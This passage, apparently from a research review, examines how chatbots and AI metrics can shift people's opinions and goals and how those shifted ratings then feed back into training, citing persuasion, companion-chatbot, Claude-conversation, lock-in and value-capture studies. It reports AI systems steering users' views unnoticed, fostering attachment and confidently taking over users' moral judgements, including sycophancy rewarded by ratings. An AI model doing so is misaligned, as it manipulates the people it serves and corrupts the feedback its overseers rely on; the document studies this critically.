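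An effect that lasts for months after 14 minutes of text is remarkable, even if it's small. But about six-sevenths of it disappeared, so a single conversation is a poor way to give someone a lasting new opinion. Many people talk to chatbots every day, and these experiments can't show whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it. They also don't show that companies train chatbots that persuade users without being told to. Here the researchers acted as an operator who wanted the influence, and they told the AI what position to argue for and how.

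### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can influence users' views even when they haven't asked for an opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people answered a post in a simulated online discussion. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was designed to favour one side of the argument. A comparison with people who wrote without help showed that the assistant influenced both the writers' essays and their own opinions.

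*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) investigated how an AI might influence people who write with it, using interviews with 19 such writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the work, replacing some of the thinking that writers usually do for themselves. The writers didn't notice the AI's influence, and they felt in full control because they could always change the text.

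People may not change much of what an AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. An AI model received one of these and wrote a paragraph on the person's behalf. The researchers then asked people to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. People made changes only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. Even when the AI had received only a rating, and so had to invent the reasons, people edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs.

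This last result shows what people are willing to put their names to, but not whether they came to believe it. Some may have agreed with the AI's reasons, while others may have wanted to finish a paid survey. In either case, a system that learned people's goals from such paragraphs would be learning partly from another model's words. The 2023 experiment did measure people's opinions, but it did so after a single writing task, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted. It also doesn't show a change in goals, because an assistant that keeps suggesting arguments for one side may simply give the writer more reasons to agree with that side.

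### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A trial of companion-style chatbots comes closer to measuring a changed goal. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot friendlier or colder with a steering vector, which shifts a model's internal activity along one direction. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and avoided one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings and to either personal or political topics.

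In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the friendly versions significantly more helpful.

People's attachment to the friendly versions did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the friendly versions reported feeling about 6 points sadder when a conversation ended than users of the cold versions did, and the difference grew. At the end, they also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points, adjusted for what each person had said at the start. Discussing personal topics instead of politics raised this intention by 7.5 points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only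 one conversation, neither friendliness nor topic had a significant effect on this intention a month later.

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it. Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Using a friendly version for a month had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

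Wanting AI companionship concerns a person's own life, so this result is closer to a changed goal than a new opinion about a tax would be. But it has other possible explanations. People who used the friendly versions also became more likely to believe that AI is conscious, and that belief may lead someone to seek a chatbot's company. Or they may have already wanted company and found a new way to get it. The trial also compared friendly versions with cold ones, so some of the difference may come from the cold versions putting people off. Participants stated their intentions as the trial was ending, and the researchers did not report whether participants went on to use a companion app.

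The researchers set the chatbot's friendliness themselves, so the study didn't test training on approval, but it suggests how such training could have the same effect. If a company chose between these versions using ratings from a single conversation, it would probably choose a friendly one, and users' stronger attachment would follow later as a side effect. The most appealing setting was moderately friendly, and the typical chatbot released in 2025 was already fairly close to it. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, friendly behaviour increased by about 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. That trend is consistent with companies optimizing for approval, but they may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

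### Asking Claude who is right

Trials can show what caused a change, but participants talk about what the researchers ask them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, actions or value judgements. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic.

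The researchers define a distorted value judgement as one that doesn't match the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide them across many situations. In their example, a woman values a forest, but a chatbot gradually pressures her into believing that economic needs should come first. She still has the facts right, but her judgement of what matters no longer reflects her own values. Someone's deep principles are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers measured how far the person handed moral judgements over to Claude, which is easier to see. Another Claude model sorted the conversations into four levels on this measure.

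- **None:** Claude helps people work out their own values and offers several points of view.
- **Mild:** People sometimes ask for Claude's opinion on values but make up their own minds.
- **Moderate:** People regularly ask Claude to judge right and wrong, for instance whether they are good people.
- **Severe:** People systematically leave moral judgement to Claude, and may say that they trust only its guidance.

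Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations reached the severe level. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind, including risks to beliefs and actions, were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8% of them.

In the conversations with a moderate or severe risk to users' value judgements, people nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude often answered confidently, calling the partner toxic or telling the person to leave, and people seldom objected.

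Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the harm had already happened, such as regret about following Claude's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements. Finding none is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because someone who regrets a judgement months later is unlikely to return to the same conversation to say so. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, with no record of what the person valued before or afterwards.

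The study measures opportunities to influence people's values, so it can't establish that Claude changed anyone's goals. It also has no baseline. Someone who asks Claude whether her partner is treating her badly might otherwise have asked her sister and accepted that answer just as readily. The study's classifications are approximate too. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rating one level off could label a moderate case severe.

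The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, actions or value judgements. Ratings were much lower when there were signs, often including regret, that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but higher when there were signs of distorted beliefs. This may be because people who had adopted a false belief didn't know it was false.

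These ratings can't show what people would have thought of a different answer to the same question. The researchers therefore tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the model favoured. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make this behaviour much more or less common. The prompts were artificial, but the result fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which a broader reward signal had restrained the sycophancy that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded.

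## When the changed judgements become the next training signal

A company that keeps collecting thumbs up and thumbs down gets them from people who already use its chatbot. If the chatbot has changed how those people judge its answers, the new ratings reflect the changed judgements, and the next round of training uses them as a measure of what people want.

Suppose a chatbot tends to tell people who have quarrelled with a relative to keep their distance for a while.

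1. Thousands of users read this advice, and some follow it.
2. Over the next few months, more of them come to think that distance is the right response to a family quarrel.
3. They give a thumbs up to answers that recommend distance and a thumbs down to answers that recommend a phone call.
4. The company retrains the chatbot on these ratings, and the chatbot recommends distance more often.

The approval rate could rise with every round either because the chatbot had got better at giving the family advice users wanted or because its advice had changed what they wanted.

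In such a loop, small early differences can grow into large ones, as they did with the songs in Lerman's MusicLab example. The chatbot's original leaning towards distance might have come from a few dozen raters, or from an accident in its training data.

### Two numbers that meet

The following example is an illustration, with rates chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Put views about family quarrels on a scale where 0 means "always phone" and 1 means "always keep your distance". Let h be the person's position and m the position that the model's answers express. The person starts at 0 and the model at 1. In each round, the person moves 10% of the gap towards the model, and retraining moves the model 30% of the gap towards the person:

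h′ = h + 0.1 × (m − h)

m′ = m + 0.3 × (h − m)

After one round, h is 0.1 and m is 0.7. After two, they are 0.16 and 0.52. They converge to 0.25. The person then agrees with the model completely, and a satisfaction survey would show no problem, but she has moved a quarter of the way to the model's starting position.

The gap shrinks by 40% a round because the two rates add up to 40%. Any other pair of rates with the same sum would give the same record of disagreement.

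| Person moves | Model moves | Gap after 5 rounds | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.08 | 1 |

In the top row, the model learned the person's view, while in the bottom row, the person adopted the model's view and the model learned nothing. A company that logs only how well its answers suit people can't tell which of these happened, because it has no record of what people thought before the model influenced them.

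In all four rows, the two at least come to rest. Now suppose that people give the highest ratings to answers that go a little further than they would go themselves. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, so this is a plausible thing for training to pick up. If training aims 0.2 beyond the person's current position, the second equation becomes

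m′ = m + 0.3 × (h + 0.2 − m).

The gap then settles at 0.15. At that distance, the person and the model each move 0.015 a round in the same direction, indefinitely. By round 53, the person has passed 1, where the model started. The company would see only a small, steady mismatch and might think one more round of training could fix it.

The two equations leave out the influence of people's friends, experiences and other sources of advice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the same two-way update and adds some of these influences. Its simulations usually have 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. People's values also respond to their friends, random exploration and changing circumstances, and some values suit the circumstances better than others.

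For a single person in steadily changing circumstances, they work out where things settle. Let v be the speed at which circumstances change, λ the rate at which the assistant updates its picture of the person, w the rate at which the person learns from experience, and α the strength of the assistant's pull on her. Then

- the gap between person and assistant is v/λ;
- the distance by which the person lags behind her circumstances is v × (α + λ)/(λ × w).

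Only the second formula contains α, the assistant's pull. With the default values from the simulations (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the gap between person and assistant is always 0.02. The person's lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no pull, 0.08 if α is 0.1, and 0.24 if α is 0.5. So the assistant could make her lag six times as large as it would be without its pull, without changing how closely the two agree.

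In this model, people use the assistant more when its picture of them is accurate. This can lead to what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, where the person and the assistant both stop matching the world, but the person keeps using the assistant heavily because the two still match each other. After a sudden large change in circumstances, a simulated population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants. Assistants that updated faster reduced the problem.

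The model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best. But someone whose values fit her society badly may be right to keep them, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social pressure can be morally necessary.

### Why a stable point need not be a good one

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce "performative" predictions, which change what they predict. Companies usually retrain their models when the data changes, and the paper examines where repeated retraining leads.

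Let m now stand for all of a model's settings. D(m) is the distribution of data that people produce when a company uses that model, and ℓ(z; m) is the model's loss, or error, on a single observation z. The average loss over data from D(m) is E with the subscript z ~ D(m). Two kinds of model then matter:

- A performatively optimal model is m_opt = arg min over m of E_{z ~ D(m)} ℓ(z; m).
- A performatively stable model is m_st = arg min over m of E_{z ~ D(m_st)} ℓ(z; m).

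"Arg min" means the m that makes the expression smallest. The optimal model has the lowest loss when we evaluate each candidate on the data it would produce. The stable model has the lowest loss of all candidates on the data it has already produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic can describe a video app. Suppose some viewers would choose football 70% of the time if left alone. The app shows more football to people it expects to choose it, and each percentage point of forecast above 50% adds 0.2 points to the true rate. A forecast of 70% produces a true rate of 74%. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, which produces a true rate of 74.8%. Repeated retraining converges on the stable point of 75%, where the forecast equals the true rate it produces.

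The optimal forecast is about 83%, which produces a true rate of about 77%. The forecast is off by nearly seven points, but its average squared error is lower than retraining's (0.183 instead of 0.188) because viewers who choose football more often are easier to predict. Minimizing the error therefore means pushing viewers further than retraining would, a small example of the auto-induced distributional shift that Krueger and colleagues studied. Neither formula has a term for the 70% of viewers who would have chosen football on their own.

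Retraining can also have several stable points. Suppose that a group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 30% of the time at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever its forecast is above 20%. A forecast of either 10% or 30% will then come true. Retraining will confirm whichever of the two the bank started with, although the borrowers are much better off with the 10% forecast.

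Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ. It must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. Finally, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, ε, must be less than γ/β. The bank breaks the third condition because a tiny change in a forecast near 20% switches the interest rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey of this research, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails.

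Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points also lie close together, so retraining can produce good predictions. This is more reassuring for a simple credit model than for a chatbot, because the loss of a large neural network isn't convex.

The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, which isn't true if people remember last year's model. In the example with h and m, every point where the two numbers are equal is stable, and which one they reach depends on the path they took. A lasting change in what someone wants similarly makes the data depend on earlier models, so the theorems cover it poorly.

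### People who know they are teaching

Ratings can change before a system has given any advice, simply because people know what the ratings are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case neither gets anything. They told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals.

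Across five experiments, these participants acted in ways that would teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. WashU, the researchers' university, reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with stakes of $1 to $6, and that people sought a fair share even when it cost them money. Those who had trained the AI kept up the new behaviour when they later played again, knowing that they were no longer training anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

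The researchers treat the result as a problem for systems that try to learn unbiased preferences from behaviour. Whether it is a problem depends on what the designers want to learn. Someone who turns down $1 to teach an AI fairness may be misrepresenting what she would normally accept while accurately showing how she thinks an AI should treat people. The persistence of the behaviour is harder to explain away, because it means that providing training data changed the people who provided it. But it may reflect a wish to be consistent, and bargaining over a few dollars in a game is very different from choosing goals in life.

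### A small bias goes in and a larger one comes out

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

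The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified new groups of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time. Then 50 new people did the task. They started out unbiased, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with the network, they gave that answer 56% of the time on average, and 61% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

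When the chain was made up only of people, those who studied the first group's answers picked up a bias of about the same size, and the people who then saw the second group's answers didn't become measurably more biased.

Noise in the human answers seems to explain why the network exaggerated the bias. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3% lean, it answered "sad" every time. A network that can't use the faces to predict people's answers will make the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer.

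Training on ratings can similarly exaggerate a small preference. If 53% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score only 0.12 higher. But training that only maximized the score would produce A every time, although almost half of the raters preferred B. People's moral judgements are noisy too, as Keswani and colleagues found with the kidney patients, so a model trained on them could exaggerate small leanings in the same way.

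In another of their experiments, Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which were of white men. Afterwards, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such change.

The loop can also improve people's judgement. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate by as much as a biased algorithm made them more biased. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's.

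The researchers did not train a second network on the answers of people biased by the first, so they showed one round of the feedback loop but not that the bias grows with further rounds. They also didn't test how long the bias lasts. They could tell that people's judgements had got worse because their main tasks had correct answers, which a company training a chatbot on opinions about family quarrels would not have.

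### From ChatGPT's vocabulary to podcasts

Changes in people's words are easier to trace than changes in their values. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied words that early versions of ChatGPT used much more than people did, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Their data run to April 2026 and include 824,634 podcast episodes with unscripted conversation. Unscripted conversation matters because a written "delve" may come from ChatGPT, while someone who says the word in conversation has made it part of her vocabulary.

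Each word was compared with words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts from 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", during a picture game. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

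Yakura and colleagues conclude that if people now speak partly like ChatGPT, even their unassisted speech is no longer a source of training data independent of models. That would undermine some researchers' hope that fresh human language would keep future models anchored to something models had not shaped.

But use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below the predicted level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. By then, people had begun to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. So people and companies can reverse the loop when they notice what it is doing, but a slow shift in what people consider a good answer would be much harder to notice than a single odd word.

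Levin Brinkmann, one of the researchers, is fairly relaxed about this. In *Role Reversals*, published in Communications of the ACM, he expects people and AI to evolve together and says that in a shared cultural space "things naturally align". That may well be true, but h and m in the earlier example also align naturally in all four rows of the table, so their alignment doesn't distinguish one row from another.

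### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, make the strongest claim about where the loop leads. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. Their hypothesis is that the loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. (Lock-in can also happen when a system keeps serving the preferences a person had at the start, which is a different mechanism.)

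They compare this with the echo chambers that people associate with feeds. A feed adapts to each user, but companies mostly train a chatbot on ratings pooled from all users, so users would share one echo chamber. A personalized chatbot would replace it with many small ones.

In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user gets a new, imprecise measurement and combines it with the chatbot's latest estimate. The chatbot's estimate in turn combines those of all the users. The chatbot's training gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of λ₂.

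The trouble comes from a mistake by the users. They treat the chatbot's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident, and the chatbot passes this confidence on to everyone else. One unit of confidence in the chatbot's estimate reaches each user as λ₂ units and comes back from each as λ₁ × λ₂ units. With N − 1 users, the total that comes back is

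(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh old evidence and everyone converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, old evidence counts for more with each cycle until it overwhelms anything new, and the group is certain to miss the true value. With 100 users, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

The result is weaker than the low threshold makes it sound. The theorem sets no minimum on the size of the error, so a group that settled on 10.01 when the truth was 10 would count as locked in to a false belief. Having millions of users also doesn't automatically mean that a chatbot meets the threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people give each opinion less weight when a group is large. They add that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do abilities that models acquire from sources other than people. The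 theorem also can't be applied directly to goals, because the model is about beliefs and there is no true value for how much someone should care about her career.

The simulations used language models in place of people. One hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each began with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that saw and summarized everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions ended up near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average opinion rose from near 0.5 to about 0.9.

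These agents had instructions to consult the authority and trust it to a set degree, and they received no new evidence. They were also copies of the same model as the authority, so they may have shared biases that led them toward the same views. Qiu and colleagues call the simulations simplified and say future ones should test how agents respond when new evidence contradicts the authority.

For evidence from real users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' own messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion, and made two predictions.

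The first prediction was that variety would fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second prediction was that the trend would turn downwards whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three updates they could test. They then followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the change wasn't caused by different people arriving. All six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

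The second result is the interesting one, because slow changes in the world can't easily explain a change in trend on the date of an update. But Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people may use it more for those tasks. The researchers also had to assume that WildChat's users resemble the people whose data OpenAI trained on. A user who raises fewer moral topics with a chatbot also hasn't necessarily changed her mind about them.

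They suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers use browser extensions to alter a chatbot's answers. An extension could show whether the answers change people, but only a company could test the retraining step. For example, it could train one version on ratings from its regular users and another on ratings from people who had never used the chatbot, then give each version to a random half of new users and compare what they come to want.

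## How AI advice and metrics alter the goals of institutions

An organization's goals can change even if everyone involved cares about the same things as before. Suppose the director of a charity that finds homes for people who sleep on the street asks an AI assistant to suggest goals for next year. The assistant lists five things that are easy to count, and the board picks the best of them, the number of people housed within 30 days. Staff start to favour people who are easy to house, because someone with an addiction and no documents may take a year to house. Donors then move their money to the charities with the highest numbers, and a smaller charity that had kept working with the hardest cases closes.

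The assistant's list limited what the board considered, a metric replaced a broader purpose, and competition for money eliminated a charity that had ignored the metric. Any of these could happen without the others. They also affect how an AI's goals are specified, because an AI company that asked the surviving charities what its software should aim for would probably hear "people housed within 30 days."

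### Risk scores and the weight of risk

Many government decisions combine a prediction with a judgement about what matters. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant until his trial must estimate the risk that he will miss his court date or commit a crime, then weigh that risk against his liberty. Supporters of risk-scoring software argue that it improves the prediction and leaves the weighing to the judge.

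*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this claim with 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half read profiles of criminal defendants, and the rest read applications for government home improvement loans. Some also saw a computer's estimate of the risk, with no recommendation, while others saw no estimate.

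Three-quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions, and the rest only estimated risks. The researchers separated the tasks because asking people to estimate a risk would make them think about risk when they decided. For each defendant or applicant, the researchers treated the average estimate as the risk that decision-makers perceived, averaging separately for people who saw a score and people who didn't.

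In the loan setting, the scores lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed (22.1% without scores and 23.1% with them). At a perceived risk of 30%, participants had an 8.7% chance of rejecting an applicant without a score and an 18.8% chance with one. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the scores had changed only people's predictions. When the simulation also included the change in how people weighed risk, the rate was 23.2%.

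In the pretrial setting, the scores made people respond more sharply to differences in risk, so that they became 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but 8.7 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulation, this change reduced detention overall, but by more for white defendants than for Black defendants, so the racial gap in detention widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

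Participants didn't seem to notice that they were weighing risk differently. Those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. A government office could therefore become more cautious about lending to poor families while its staff sincerely said that risk should matter less.

The loan result depends on the assumption that the people making decisions perceived the same risks as the people making estimates. But the researchers paid a bonus for accurate estimates, which gave the estimators a reason to copy the score. If many decision-makers ignored the score, they would have rejected about as many applicants as before, and the researchers would have counted this as extra caution. That explanation fits the pretrial setting less well, because the scores clearly changed decisions there.

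The participants were also laypeople. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. That experiment couldn't show whether the judges gave risk more weight or only changed their estimates of it.

### Child welfare workers who kept their own view

Professionals handling real cases may largely ignore a risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where child welfare workers decided which of 207 reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly chose some teams to also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would have to leave home within two years.

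The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, both times towards investigating the family more closely. Overall, scores and decisions were not significantly associated. Workers tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number." When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually explained why the software was wrong, for instance because its data didn't show that a counsellor was already working with the family.

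The county's procedure may have protected the workers' judgement, because they looked at the score after discussing the case and reaching an initial decision. Green and Chen's participants saw a score alongside the profile. The recordings also come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. Eiermann and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from a larger trial that workers with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones, which would be a small move towards caution.

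An organization can also follow a tool's priorities when its front-line staff don't. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a government tool that recommended detention much more often after June 2017. Officers disagreed with it slightly more often than before, but supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. The supervisors may have been under other pressure to detain people, so the tool alone may not explain their decisions. Still, the agency could become stricter without persuading its officers that it should.

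These studies all concern a single number, the risk score. An AI system that drafts a list of options, or summarizes 3,000 letters to a town council, could have more influence than a score because officials can't weigh an option they never see. A council that cares most about lonely pensioners will still choose a road scheme if the list contains only road schemes. The risk-score experiments don't measure how often this happens.

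### When the number becomes the goal

An institution can also change its goals when it adopts a measurable target. C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives a name to one way this happens. Value capture has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working them out.
2. Something in their surroundings offers an explicit version of those values, typically simplified or numerical.
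3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen mostly discusses institutional metrics, but Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes him as saying that a technology can also supply the simplified version of a value.

One of his main examples is the *US News & World Report* ranking of law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder had studied. Before the ranking, schools pursued different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby. The ranking formula gave no credit for serving the community, so a school that kept to that mission fell in the ranking and lost applicants and donations. Most schools eventually reorganized around the formula.

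According to Nguyen, the administrators may have kept their old values and followed the ranking only because they had to, which he calls perverse incentives. Most applicants, however, seemed to care about the ranking itself, which he counts as value capture. Either way, the school ends up pursuing a different objective, and the effect is much the same for someone who wanted free legal help from its students.

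Governments may be open to capture too. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries, with a long warning that the index was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became very keen to improve their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen treats this as capture, but a minister might also expect a better rank to impress voters.

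Capture can be hard to spot because people may keep describing their values in the same words while applying them differently. Nguyen calls this application capture. A university department's mission statement might still say that it values understanding, even though the department uses citation counts to decide whose work has succeeded and whom to hire.

According to the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a hospital wants to treat emergency patients quickly and sets a limit of four hours. Staff start moving patients to a side room after three hours and 55 minutes, so the figures improve while patients wait as long as ever. Value capture is a different failure, in which the measure replaces the original goal. Managers come to think that a good hospital simply is one with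 good four-hour figures, which could happen even if the figures were accurate.

This difference affects whether the problem gets corrected, because a manager who wants only good figures has no reason to look for the side room, while one who still wants prompt care can discover it and change the target.

Using a simple target can be reasonable. Nguyen does not count it as value capture when people use a number as a tool and regularly check whether it still serves what they care about. Even full value capture can bring benefits, such as motivation and easy communication. He objects mainly that a ready-made value can't fit the particular person or group that adopts it, because an institution designed it to count large numbers of people in the same way.

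Institutions had targets and rankings long before AI. But an optimizer needs a numerical score, so an institution that wants to use an optimizer has to choose something to count. It may then get much more of what it counts than it could before.

### Facebook's points and the parties that chased them

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for Facebook's product teams. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* quotes him as saying they would focus less on relevant content and more on "meaningful social interactions."

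The company then had to decide what counted as meaningful. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes its point system. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a puppy photo with 200 likes and three significant comments would earn 290 points, while a post that insulted half its readers and got 20 likes and 30 long, angry comments would earn 920.

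In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while videos and articles about animals did poorly. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, but that in the end "you use what works." Some European parties told Facebook they had even shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

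Like the law school administrators, these parties apparently disliked what they were doing. Their shift in policy positions is the closest thing here to a change of goals. A party that adopts a position because it spreads well may have to act on it if it wins, whether or not its leaders believe in it.

Competition can have this effect even if no organization adapts. Suppose five angry news sites and five calm ones start with equal audiences, and the ranking makes the angry sites grow by 5% a month and the calm ones shrink by 5%. After a year, the angry sites have 77% of the audience, and after two years they have 92%. No editor's goals have changed, but most of what people read now comes from editors who favor conflict.

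Facebook's own goals may have narrowed as well. Peretti's complaint that the ranking didn't reward posts that led to meaningful interactions was about Goodhart's law. In 2020, a team proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if it significantly reduced the company's measure of meaningful interactions. That looks like value capture, because the measure had become a reason to reject a change meant to make interactions healthier. But the documents show that Facebook was worried about falling engagement before it introduced the new ranking, so the measure may have captured fairly well what its executives wanted from the start.

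### How much the Facebook evidence supports

The evidence from political parties is self-reported, and the 80% figure is the party's own estimate. Unnamed parties spoke to Facebook's researchers, whose internal reports journalists later described. Parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, and BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, but its source is an April 2019 Facebook document about the same kind of interviews, so it adds little independent support.

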